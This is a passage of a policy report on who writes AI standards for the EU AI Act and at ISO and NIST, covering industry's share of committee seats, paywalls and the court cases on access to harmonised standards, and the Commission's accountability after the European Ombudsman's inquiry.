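The LinkedIn list is also missing at least 57 people, because the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. Industry's share of 200 experts would be 39% if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68% if all of them did. Industry members may be more likely to advertise their membership, because companies such as Oracle use their standards work as publicity, while a civil servant has less to gain from mentioning it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, sees no reason to think that one group advertises its membership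 more than another.

The questionnaire has the opposite weakness, since it covers only the people who answered. Experts who care about diversity may have been more willing to complete a survey about it. Without the response rate, nobody outside the committee can tell how much this affected the results.

Even an exact membership list would not show who does the work. The task group planned to compare its results with attendance at JTC 21's plenary meetings, which drew more than 160 participants in May 2025 and about 200 that November. But plenaries mostly deal with strategy, and experts settle the wording in working groups. Records of who attended each drafting session and who proposed each clause would be better evidence of influence than membership or plenary attendance.

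### National committees and their votes

Evidence is firmer about the people who decide how countries vote, because some national bodies publish the membership of their AI committees. In France, Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than half of the committee's members came from industry, 18% from research and 4% from civil society. The British committee had 89 members, more than half from industry and two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry.

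A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to make nearly the same point, then realising they all had the same manager. What looks like broad agreement in such a meeting may be one company's opinion.

Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They have to present the position their national body has agreed, so Microsoft cannot cast Ireland's vote as it likes. But they can still decide when to ask a question or how firmly to support a proposal.

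The national vote can also act as a check on the working groups. National bodies rejected the first full draft of EN 18286 after its working group had agreed on it unanimously. It is not clear from the result alone whether companies, consumer groups or governments were behind the objections.

Small firms, societal groups and academics may find it hard to join these committees. In a survey of 14 member states, eight had no office or contact person to help them take part in national standards work, according to the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024).

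### SC 42 and NIST's consortium

Corporate employees hold many of the leading positions in SC 42. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee. Its working group leaders included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft. These positions matter because a working group's leader decides when the group has reached consensus.

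There is no recent count of SC 42's experts by employer. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study in which industry and consultants made up half the participants in ISO's work and non-governmental organisations made up 3%. That study is too old and too general to show much about SC 42, an AI committee created in 2017. People who attend both SC 42 and JTC 21 told the group that SC 42 is much less diverse.

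Three frontier developers, Google, Microsoft and Meta, sit on the British committee that sends national views to both SC 42 and JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory lists nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, but its list is incomplete. Both companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee edited. If neither company takes part, a future standard on frontier models would be written without people who test some of the most capable systems.

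Poorer countries can take part, at least formally. SC 42's parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 29 voting countries for its May 2025 plenary, including Nigeria, Zimbabwe, Indonesia and Ecuador. Ethiopia and Rwanda were among the six observers.

A country can have a vote and still lack people to write the text. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* begins with the group on foundational standards. Of the first four experts listed, one was still willing to contribute, one had asked to leave, and two had offered to help and then stopped responding. India has a large software industry, so a smaller country would presumably struggle more. After Canada proposed making it easier to participate, SC 42 surveyed its members in 2025 about how they recruit and keep experts.

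Frontier developers are more visible at NIST. In February 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support NIST's work on AI safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, as did universities and civil society groups. Members contribute expertise under research agreements with NIST, but they do not vote on its guidance. The membership list therefore shows which organisations have regular contact with NIST's staff, but gives little indication of who decides the wording.

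### Funded seats for consumers, workers and small firms

EU law requires the European standards bodies to involve small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers. The EU funds one organisation for each. The amounts in the table are annual averages for all their work on standards, of which AI is only a part.

| Organisation | Represents | EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
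| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group and co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Follows the work but takes little part in technical discussions |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups |
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Leads the group responsible for risk management and quality management |

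None of the four can vote on the finished standard. They can propose and contest wording in the working groups, and Small Business Standards leads a group, which gives it some control over that group's meetings. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*, ETUC's own task force on AI standards met in June 2025 and sent the working group joint comments on two drafts.

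The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU money covers most of these organisations' costs, while Corporate Europe Observatory says the funding is often insufficient. Both can be true, because a grant may pay for the meetings an organisation attends but be too small for it to attend more. If a full-time expert costs €90,000 a year, ETUC's whole grant would pay for four people, who would have to cover machinery, workplace safety and raw materials as well as AI.

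ANEC has used foundation money to train nine consumer professionals from eight countries to join their national AI committees. This is a sensible use of a small budget, because those committees decide how their countries vote and ANEC has no vote of its own. However, the European funding does not give the four organisations an automatic right to take part in ISO and IEC. When SC 42 met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the contributors to ETUC's newsletter on AI standards could attend in person.

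Small Business Standards represents businesses, so it doesn't fit neatly with the idea that funded groups balance the power of industry. It had 71 experts in 2023, 17 of them in information and communication technology, according to Olabarria's *Advancing inclusivity*. A ten-person AI company may want both protection from Microsoft's influence and rules that cost less to follow than ETUC would accept. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal influence in standards committees among the problems facing AI providers. Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, so part of the industry shares the campaigners' complaint.

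### From membership to content

Holding a majority on a committee does not prove that a group weakened a text. The best-documented test of such influence is the dispute over whether ISO/IEC 42001 should be the AI Act's quality management standard. An expert active in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that US technology companies pushed hard for its use. Adopting it would have suited companies that already followed it.

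Other experts objected that a standard about an organisation's processes was a poor fit for a law about products. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what suited the Act and write the rest afresh, which resulted in EN 18286. The argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large companies wanted such delays, but the delay alone doesn't confirm this, since sincere disagreements can take just as long.

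The companies also lost in large part because the Commission judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The Commission could refuse to cite a European copy of the standard, so the standard's supporters would have gained little by winning the argument inside the committee. JTC 21 did later back adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard, with 21 national bodies in favour, none against and five abstentions.

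The dispute over the word "risk" supports the critics better. According to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged ISO's definition until it came up in JTC 21, where it could affect how the AI Act was applied. The expert feared that companies could use the definition to weigh human rights against profit. A committee with more consumer and worker representatives might have noticed the problem earlier. But the definition came from ISO's general work on risk management, so its use in SC 42 is not evidence that AI companies designed it to weaken the Act.

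It is harder to find a clause that civil society changed. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits ANEC with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning and calling for clear requirements, but does not identify any passage that ANEC shaped. The October 2025 draft includes guidance on consulting the people an AI system affects, which consumer groups and unions would presumably welcome. Because the working papers are confidential, outsiders cannot tell who proposed this guidance.

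Time pressure can explain some changes to a draft without any lobbying. JTC 21's draft on risk management once included an annex of risks for providers to consider. The working group set the annex aside to finish the main text sooner and planned to return to it in 2026 as a separate project. The screening company may therefore have to start its risk assessment without a common list that could have prompted it to check for age bias.

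Corporate Europe Observatory's source also says lobbying is why many ISO and IEC documents on AI only give recommendations. Companies have a plausible motive, since requirements cost them money. But countries with different laws also find it easier to agree on advice than on obligations. To know which explanation matters more, someone would need to see which requirements were rejected and who opposed them.

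Companies probably have the most influence at the start of a project. A working group often starts with no text and asks for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. JTC 21 also borrows heavily from international texts. Its progress chart listed the editors of seven ISO and IEC standards, and six of the seven represented companies. Other members can amend a company's draft, but they have to notice what is missing and persuade the group to add it.

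### The case for industry's place at the table

The Commission defends industry's central role on the grounds that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the standards. A committee without developers might require the screening company to compare rejection rates between religious groups, without realising that the company doesn't know its applicants' religions. The company couldn't use that standard, so it would protect nobody.

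The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups. Those rules would bar AI providers from the committee. JTC 21 would struggle without them. Commission officials told its November 2025 plenary that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise, and Davenport's outline of the bias standard includes a note beside the section on measuring bias that help is welcome.

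This is a good argument for having companies on the committees, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much harm is acceptable. An engineer at the screening company knows better than most people how to measure a difference in rejection rates, but that gives her no special authority on whether older applicants should have to accept a difference of three percentage points. Her employer also has a financial interest in the answer.

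*Standardised bias* notes that CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such a question on their own, and that stakeholders with opposing interests may never reach consensus on it. The EESC's *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* recommends better funding for unions, civil society and small firms. This would make the negotiation fairer but would not guarantee an agreement.

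As a narrower reform, the standards bodies could allow each corporate group only one speaker in a working group, even if several countries nominate its staff. Microsoft's engineers could still explain how their systems work, but the working group's leader would no longer mistake one company's opinion for that of several countries.

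## Who can read the standards: copyright and paywalls

People outside the committees usually have to pay to read a finished standard. ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright in their documents and sell copies, mostly through the national standards bodies. NIST doesn't charge for its documents. Work by federal employees has no copyright within the US, so an American newspaper could reprint NIST's own text in full.

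### What the texts cost

ISO charges 225 Swiss francs for the 51 pages of ISO/IEC 42001. European countries have adopted the same text, but the price varies widely by country. The Estonian standards body EVS (2026) sells it for €32.24, while the Irish edition, NSAI's *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), costs €82 before tax. DIN charges at least €161.20 for a German translation. BSI charges £322, more than ten times the Estonian price, although it tells customers that the European version has no technical differences from ISO's.

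The price of the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, depends on the seller. Standards Australia's shop lists it at $0.00 and the reseller Intertek Inform also gives it away, but the Estonian shop charges €272.12. ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, offers some of its standards free through an online portal. A review for the committee recommended clearer criteria for deciding which ones.

EVS charges €32.24 for EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, or from €2.48 to browse the text. The German edition from DIN costs at least €149.80.

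| Document | Seller | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO | CHF 225 |
| ISO/IEC 42001, European adoption | EVS | €32.24 |
| | NSAI | €82 before tax |
| | DIN (German) | from €161.20 |
| | BSI | £322 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Standards Australia | Free |
| | EVS | €272.12 |
| EN 18286 | EVS | €32.24 |
| | DIN (German) | from €149.80 |
| AI RMF, NIST AI 800-1 | NIST | Free |

### The bill for checking one claim

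If a company that sells screening software advertises that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, a journalist who wants to know what that means needs the standard and the vocabulary it relies on. If she finds the free copy of the vocabulary, she only has to pay for the standard, which costs CHF 225 from ISO or €32.24 from an Estonian shop.

She has to pay more if she wants to examine the company's work more closely. ISO/IEC 42005 contains the guidance on impact assessments, and ISO sells it with ISO/IEC 42001 for CHF 365 in its *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package*. If the company also claims to follow ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, that standard adds about CHF 155, judging by the undiscounted price of ISO's *AI and information security management package*. The three documents together then cost her about CHF 520.

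A small auditor checking a claim about EN 18286 may need only that standard. According to the extract in CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), the October 2025 draft has no normative references, which are other documents a reader must have to apply a standard. The draft prints in full the many definitions it takes from ISO documents. For more on fundamental rights, however, it refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which was then still a working draft and not on sale.

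Seven other European standards were still in preparation in autumn 2026. Once they are ready, the auditor will need more documents, because a provider can name a different standard for each essential requirement. If each costs as much as EN 18286, the full set of eight will cost about €258 in Estonia and €1,198 in Germany. An auditor can pass this cost on to a client, but a rejected job applicant who only wants to know whether she has grounds for a complaint cannot.

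### Why the bodies sell their standards

*Is it really all about the money?*, an article on the future of European standardisation, explains that the European standards bodies rely on sales to finance their work. Employers pay for the time and travel of the experts on the committees, but the bodies also need paid staff to organise votes, edit drafts and arrange translations. If sales fell, the bodies would have to charge members more, do less or ask governments for money. Higher membership fees would make it even harder for small firms and charities to join the committees.

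IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance services, describes a second risk. Many European standards are adopted ISO or IEC texts. If the EU makes these texts free while ISO and IEC still charge for them elsewhere, the international bodies may stop allowing Europe to adopt them. European committees would then have to write more standards themselves, which would be a serious problem for JTC 21 because it is already behind schedule.

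These arguments are plausible, but there are few figures to support them. JTC 1's review found that a lack of data made it hard to assess the value of its own free standards. Hypothetically, if EN 18286 sold 5,000 copies at an average of €80, it would bring in €400,000, about a tenth of what the EU already pays each year to ANEC, ECOS, ETUC and Small Business Standards for their work on standards. The EU could afford to replace the income from one standard, but doing so for every harmonised standard, from toys to lifts, would cost far more.

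The range of prices also weakens the case for the highest ones. BSI and EVS sell the same requirements, so the cost of writing them can't explain why BSI charges ten times as much as EVS.

### The judgment on toy standards

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021. The organisations appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

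The case depended on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents held by EU institutions. An institution must withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice found such an interest and annulled the Commission's refusal to release the standards. The Court's press release, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys* (2024), gives as the central reason that the standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects.

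The Court built on *James Elliott*, its 2016 judgment that a cited harmonised standard is part of EU law. It reasoned that the rule of law requires free access to the law, so that people can find out their rights and duties, and those whom a law protects can check whether companies are obeying it. They may need the standard to do that. An older applicant rejected by the screening software may need it for much the same reason as a parent worried about a toy may need the toy standard.

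The organisations had also argued that copyright could not protect harmonised standards at all, and the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had largely agreed. The Court did not decide this point, because the organisations had won on their other argument. On the day of the judgment, CEN and CENELEC welcomed the fact that the judges had not followed the Advocate General, in a statement titled *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). The title is too confident, since a later case could raise the question again.

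The organisations' lawyers were also confident, predicting "a full reset of the European Standardisation System" (Euronews, 2024). More than two years later, the national bodies were still selling harmonised standards.

### Asking the Commission for a copy

The judgment requires the European Commission to release cited standards on request, but it does not require the standards bodies to put them online for free. The Commission accepts that it has to disclose standards that form part of EU law. It normally has 15 working days to answer a request under the regulation, and it can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases.

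This rule has applied to EN 18286 since the Official Journal cited it in October 2026, so the journalist can ask the Commission for the text instead of buying it. But she can't simply post her copy for her readers, because copyright may still limit what people do with documents they receive, as CEN and CENELEC stressed after the judgment. Each reader who wants the full text has to buy it or file their own request.

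The Court's reason for ordering disclosure doesn't apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because the Official Journal has not cited the standard's European adoption for the AI Act. This matters for frontier AI because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

The Commission could make access much easier by publishing each cited standard online next to its citation, where anyone can read it. It would probably have to pay the standards bodies for a licence. That would be a reasonable use of public money, since the EU pays to publish the rest of its laws.

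### The challenge from ISO and IEC

Some harmonised standards are adopted ISO or IEC texts. On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release such texts too, and on 6 December ISO and IEC asked the General Court to annul that decision. Their case is T-631/24. The notice in the Official Journal, General Court's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), summarises their arguments:

- The 2024 judgment concerned only European harmonised standards, so the Commission should have assessed separately whether the public interest justified releasing international ones.
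- Disclosure damages ISO's and IEC's commercial interests and breaches the EU's obligations under world trade agreements, which rely on the two bodies' standards.
- The Commission deprived them of their intellectual property without fair compensation.
- It gives copies to people anywhere in the world, including those to whom EU law doesn't apply.
- It did not consult them first.

There appears to be no published ruling yet. The first argument looks hard to win for a standard cited in the Official Journal. The Court of Justice based its reasoning on a standard's legal effects, which are the same whether a European or an international body drafted it. A toy manufacturer, or a parent checking up on it, needs the text in either case.

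The argument about compensation seems stronger, because a court could accept that people need to read the text and still hold that the EU should pay for it. The complaint about worldwide access also has some merit, because the Court's reasoning concerned people who live under EU law. A request from a company on another continent that wants to avoid ISO's price has much less to do with the rule of law.

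The case could affect the AI Act through ISO/IEC 24970, the logging standard, which JTC 21 is adopting from SC 42. If the Official Journal cites the standard and ISO and IEC win, providers and the public may have to pay for a text the Commission would otherwise release. The case is less likely to affect EN 18286 because JTC 21 wrote it.

### Why drafts remain closed

The Commission holds that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it argued that a standard has no legal effect under the AI Act, and so is not part of EU law, until it is cited in the Official Journal. In its view, unless there is an overriding public interest, it must protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC and refuse to release the draft. It applies the same reasoning to meeting minutes.

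Under the standards bodies' rules, experts assign the rights to use their contributions to CEN and CENELEC, for the benefit of the national members. Working documents are supposed to stay within the organisations involved in the work.

The Commission's reading follows from the judgment, but the Court has not confirmed it. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process. Another court could find a different public interest in releasing them, for example because a future standard will affect fundamental rights.

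People can influence a standard only while it is a draft, and by the time the Commission has to release EN 18286, the chance to comment has passed. The Commission replies that anyone can review a draft during the public enquiry, which is partly true. The Greek standards body put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website, but access was less convenient elsewhere. The Slovenian edition has a free extract, with a notice forbidding readers to reproduce any of it. DIN sold a bilingual edition for at least €149.80 while the draft was open for comment in Germany, although it also generally lets people read and comment on drafts through a free online portal.

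During an enquiry, the public sees only one version of the draft. A consumer group that wants to know whether the committee weakened a clause also needs the earlier versions, which stay on the committee's private platform. By contrast, anyone could compare the two published drafts of NIST AI 800-1 and see what the agency had removed.

### The American approach

Public.Resource.Org also fought the leading US case. ASTM, which writes standards for materials and products, and two other American bodies sued it for copyright infringement after it posted their standards. In September 2023, in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a non-profit may post a standard free of charge if a government has incorporated it by reference into law. The court treated this as fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. It did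 not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

The court considered that Public.Resource.Org made no profit from the copies, that it posted them to inform people about the law, and that a standard incorporated into law is very close to legal text. The ruling did not protect copies of 32 standards that differed from the incorporated versions.

Under the European ruling, a person can obtain a cited standard from the Commission but may not be free to republish it. The American ruling allows a non-profit that already has an incorporated standard to put it online for everyone, but doesn't oblige anyone to supply the first copy.

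The case also produced some evidence on whether free copies ruin a standards body. The copies had been online for years, yet the three bodies could not show that they had lost sales as a result, and ASTM's sales had grown. This is encouraging but not conclusive for Europe, because American laws often refer to old editions, while professionals want the newest one. The Official Journal usually cites current editions, so free copies compete more directly with those on sale.

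In October 2024 a federal court in Pennsylvania refused ASTM's request for a preliminary order against UpCodes, a for-profit company that publishes building codes and the standards they incorporate, because UpCodes was likely to succeed with a fair use defence. ASTM appealed. Standards bodies have supported the Pro Codes Act, a bill that would let them keep their copyright in incorporated standards if they made the texts free to read online. In July 2024 the bill won a majority in the House of Representatives but fell just short of the two-thirds required under the procedure used. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

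These copyright disputes have little effect on AI standards for now. The Texas law names only a free NIST document, so it would be hard to argue that Texas had made ISO/IEC 42001 part of its law. Colorado's repealed law named that standard, which would have given Public.Resource.Org a better argument for posting it online.

### Quoting a standard against the company that cites it

The paywall is most useful to a company when the standard requires less than its name suggests. Suppose the screening company tells a rejected applicant that it manages bias "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001". Reading the standard would show her that the company chose its limit of three percentage points itself, but if she can't read it, she may well assume that the limit comes from ISO.

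A journalist may be able to read the definitions for free, because ISO publishes many of them on its Online Browsing Platform. European copyright law also generally allows short quotations for criticism or review, so she can print a definition in an article, though it is harder to establish what the definition means in context.

A critic who quoted only ISO/IEC 42001's short definition of "risk" could give the false impression that the standard ignores harm to the public, which other clauses cover. Readers who have only that quotation, or only a company's summary of the standard, can't check the other clauses and have to trust someone who bought the text.

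Auditors and large developers can easily afford the standards, so they could agree on what "acceptable risk" means while most of the people exposed to the risk have never seen the text. Developers could reduce this problem without waiting for ISO to change its prices. For example, OpenAI could name the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 that it follows and publish the risk criteria it has set under them. Outsiders could then check its decisions against those criteria and would need to buy the standard only to check its wording.

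## Who answers for the text: courts, the Commission and the White House

Nobody elects the people who write AI standards, so a rejected job applicant who dislikes a committee's reading of "acceptable" can't vote its members out. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, because unelected officials at central banks and EU agencies also make rules. Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy, the participation of the people affected and the quality of the results. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added a third, the quality of the procedure between participation and results.

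### Three tests of legitimacy

Their work gives three tests, which the literature calls input, throughput and output legitimacy.

- Who had a say? The people a rule affects, or representatives they chose, should take part in making it.
- Was the procedure open and fair? Outsiders should be able to see how the drafters reached their decision, and someone should be able to challenge it.
- Is the result good? The rule should solve the problem at a reasonable cost.

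A rule can do well on one test and badly on another. Five excellent engineers meeting in secret might find the best way to limit biased rejections, while a public consultation with thousands of participants might produce a limit nobody can measure.

None of the three bodies gives older job applicants much say. The groups that might speak for them have no vote in JTC 21 and are scarcer in SC 42, and NIST's staff can disregard their letters. But NIST's staff work for an elected president, so voters have an indirect influence over NIST that they lack over SC 42.

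EN 18286 has had legal effect only since October 2026, so it is too early to say much about its results. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF are older, but there is little evidence on whether companies that follow them cause less harm than companies that don't.

Procedure takes longer to assess because it depends on who can inspect the drafters' work and who can overrule them. Both differ greatly between Europe, the United States and the international bodies.

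### A cracked building in Dublin

In Europe, courts can make the final decision on what a harmonised standard means. *The harmonized standards before the ECJ* (Volpato, 2017) recounts the leading case. In 2004, Irish Asphalt supplied crushed rock for the foundations of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Cracks then appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the building became unusable. The builder, James Elliott Construction, repaired it at its own expense and sued the supplier. The Irish High Court found that the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell and crack a building, and did not meet the Irish version of EN 13242, a harmonised standard.

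On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, a procedure national judges use when a case depends on the meaning of EU law. The Court first had to decide whether it could interpret EN 13242, since a private association had written it and no company was obliged to follow it.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the judges decided that they could, for the following reasons:

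1. The Court may interpret texts by bodies outside the EU institutions if those texts implement EU law. Otherwise the same law could mean different things in different countries.
2. A text does not have to be binding for the Court to interpret it.
3. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, the standard's provisions determine whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity and can circulate freely in the EU.
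4. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no such effects until the Commission publishes the reference.

The Court concluded that a cited harmonised standard "forms part of EU law".

The rest of the judgment limited what this meant for the builder. The presumption exists to let products circulate, so the Irish courts did not have to apply it when deciding whether the rock was of "merchantable quality" under Irish sales law. EN 13242 also did not determine how or when the parties had to prove that the rock was defective.

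The ruling gives a rejected applicant only an indirect route to the Court. She would need a national court case in which the standard's meaning mattered, and the judge would have to refer the question. An answer usually takes more than a year. The Court could then explain what a clause of EN 18286 requires, but it probably would not add a limit on biased rejections if the committee had left one out.

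Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Volpato describes the earlier position as a kind of immunity from judicial scrutiny, and notes that the case concerned only the Court's power to interpret standards. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expects the judgment to bring European judges into closer contact with technical standards. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) reads "part of EU law" narrowly, as a statement about the Court's jurisdiction in preliminary rulings. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Court's 2024 decision on toy standards, which ordered their disclosure on the basis that they are part of EU law.

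### May a private body make these choices?

Before the judgment, the Court's Advocate General described the drafting of harmonised standards as "controlled" legislative delegation to a private body. The Court reached the same result but called the standard a "necessary implementation measure" instead.

The choice of words matters because *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment, allows European institutions to delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not wide discretion to make policy. The drafters of a standard need little discretion if they only work out the technical details of a law, but they are making policy if they decide how much unfairness job applicants must bear. Responding to the Advocate General's opinion, Medzmariashvili had already asked in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards?* whether the EU could lawfully delegate rule-making to standards bodies.

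The objection is stronger for AI standards than for EN 13242, which covers crushed rock. The Commission's request for EN 13242 specified the product types and characteristics the standard had to cover, and the Court cited this precision as evidence of control. The AI request also lists its subjects, but in less precise terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the real rule-making under the Act would probably happen in standardisation. The European Ombudsman's letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, similarly points out that CEN and CENELEC face "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights.

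Environmental campaigners had raised the issue before the AI Act existed. ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) warned against delegating political decisions and called for stronger control by the Commission.

A defender of the system can reply that JTC 21 has mostly avoided these choices by letting providers set the limits on risk. This makes the committee's power easier to defend in court, but providers are even less accountable to job applicants than the committee is, and they profit from lenient limits. A court that applied *Meroni* strictly might therefore protect the principle of democratic law-making without helping applicants, unless lawmakers then set the limits themselves.

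The judgment led to closer supervision. *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction* (Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017) says that it caused a "serious crisis of faith" in the belief that standards were purely voluntary, and that the European Parliament called for more control in July 2017. The European Commission says its response included a new template for standardisation requests and new guidance for the officials who check finished standards. It also moved citations of standards from the part of the Official Journal for communications to the part for legislation.

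### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to her about how the Commission supervised AI standards (case 1974/2025/MIK).

The dispute had begun that January, when the Commission told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In May the group asked for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, and for the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles risk and quality management. In August, after the group had complained, the Commission replied that it held no such documents.

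The complaint rested on *James Elliott*. If harmonised standards are part of EU law, the group argued, the rule of law also applies to the way they come into being. It wanted the Commission to ensure that:

- the public can see which organisations the experts work for
- consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent
- minutes and working documents are public
- different interests in society have more balanced representation

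Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She sent 13 questions and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members' names and affiliations. She wrote that the Commission's denial of responsibility seemed "difficult to reconcile with recent case law".

The Commission replied more carefully on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it had to monitor the work in detail and check each finished standard, and said the complaint had quoted its earlier answer incompletely. But it said its role was to make sure that a standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. If the standard does, the Commission said, it has no power to interfere with the technical content, which is the standards bodies' responsibility.

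This division works badly for a limit on biased rejections, which is both a technical figure and a legal judgement. If the Commission checked only that the standard was legally coherent, no public institution would have made the legal judgement. The Commission says it will check whether standards guarantee a level of protection, so it could reject a limit as too lenient, but it would need its own view of what level is acceptable.

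According to the reply, outsiders can also learn little about the drafters. On JTC 21's online platform, even the Commission can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs her. The chair presents the code of conduct at the start of each meeting. Under the code, participants who use information from the discussion that is not in the official minutes may not reveal who else took part, or for whom they work, without the other person's consent. CEN and CENELEC pointed out that they had gone beyond their usual practice for AI, with a website for the committee, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

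European Ombudsman Anjinho was largely satisfied with the explanation of how the Commission monitors JTC 21, but not with the secrecy. In her letter of 30 April 2026, she asked for a meeting before 16 June. She wanted to know whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness, and how it would deal with requests for documents from the drafting process.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use its existing means to make the bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of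 EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in the headline.

The Commission can cite the decision as an independent finding that its supervision was adequate, while campaigners can point out that the Ombudsman shared their main concern. But the Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and a finding of no maladministration is not an endorsement of the standards. The decision also came six weeks after EN 18286, the first AI standard, gained legal effect, which was too late to open up its drafting.

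There is a reasonable case for keeping individual remarks secret, but it doesn't extend to a list of employers. An engineer may be more willing to admit that her company's bias test is unreliable if her words won't appear in a newspaper. People also find it easier to give up a position they haven't defended in public. JTC 21 could publish the list, and minutes that record the arguments without naming the speakers, and lose little of the candour it wants to protect.

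### What the Commission could require

The Commission already has some leverage over the standards bodies. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, requires them to report to the Commission each year and send it drafts on request. For AI, they must also report every six months on how they have involved small businesses and civil society. In its next standardisation request, the Commission could require them to publish experts' affiliations. However, CEN and CENELEC could refuse the request, and the Commission would then have to obtain the standards another way.

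Changing the regulation itself would be firmer. The Commission published an evaluation of it in June 2025 and has announced a revision. The evaluation found that groups representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment still struggle with the length and cost of the work, and with how standards bodies govern themselves. Lawmakers could require every committee that writes harmonised standards to publish its members' affiliations. They could also exempt committees whose work has no bearing on fundamental rights, such as those that write standards for screws, because few people need to know who sits on them.

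### NIST and changes of government

NIST is much more open than JTC 21 or SC 42. It also belongs to a department whose head the president appoints, which exposes its vocabulary to politics, as the following decisions show.

| Date | Decision | Effect on NIST's terms |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | NIST adopts the order's definition of "dual-use foundation model" |
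| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | The definition survives only in drafts and older documents |
| June 2025 | The AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | "Safety" disappears from the name |
| July 2025 | The White House tells NIST to remove certain topics from the AI RMF | NIST begins a revision |
| September 2026 | An order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" | NIST starts to write of "SI systems" |

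Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. He presented it as a break with regulation that had limited innovators in the name of national security. CAISI became the industry's main contact in government for testing models and took on the task of resisting foreign rules that the government considers burdensome for American companies. Much of the technical work continued. NIST later published guidance on benchmarks and on the statistics of evaluation that does not depend on whether the institute's name includes "safety".

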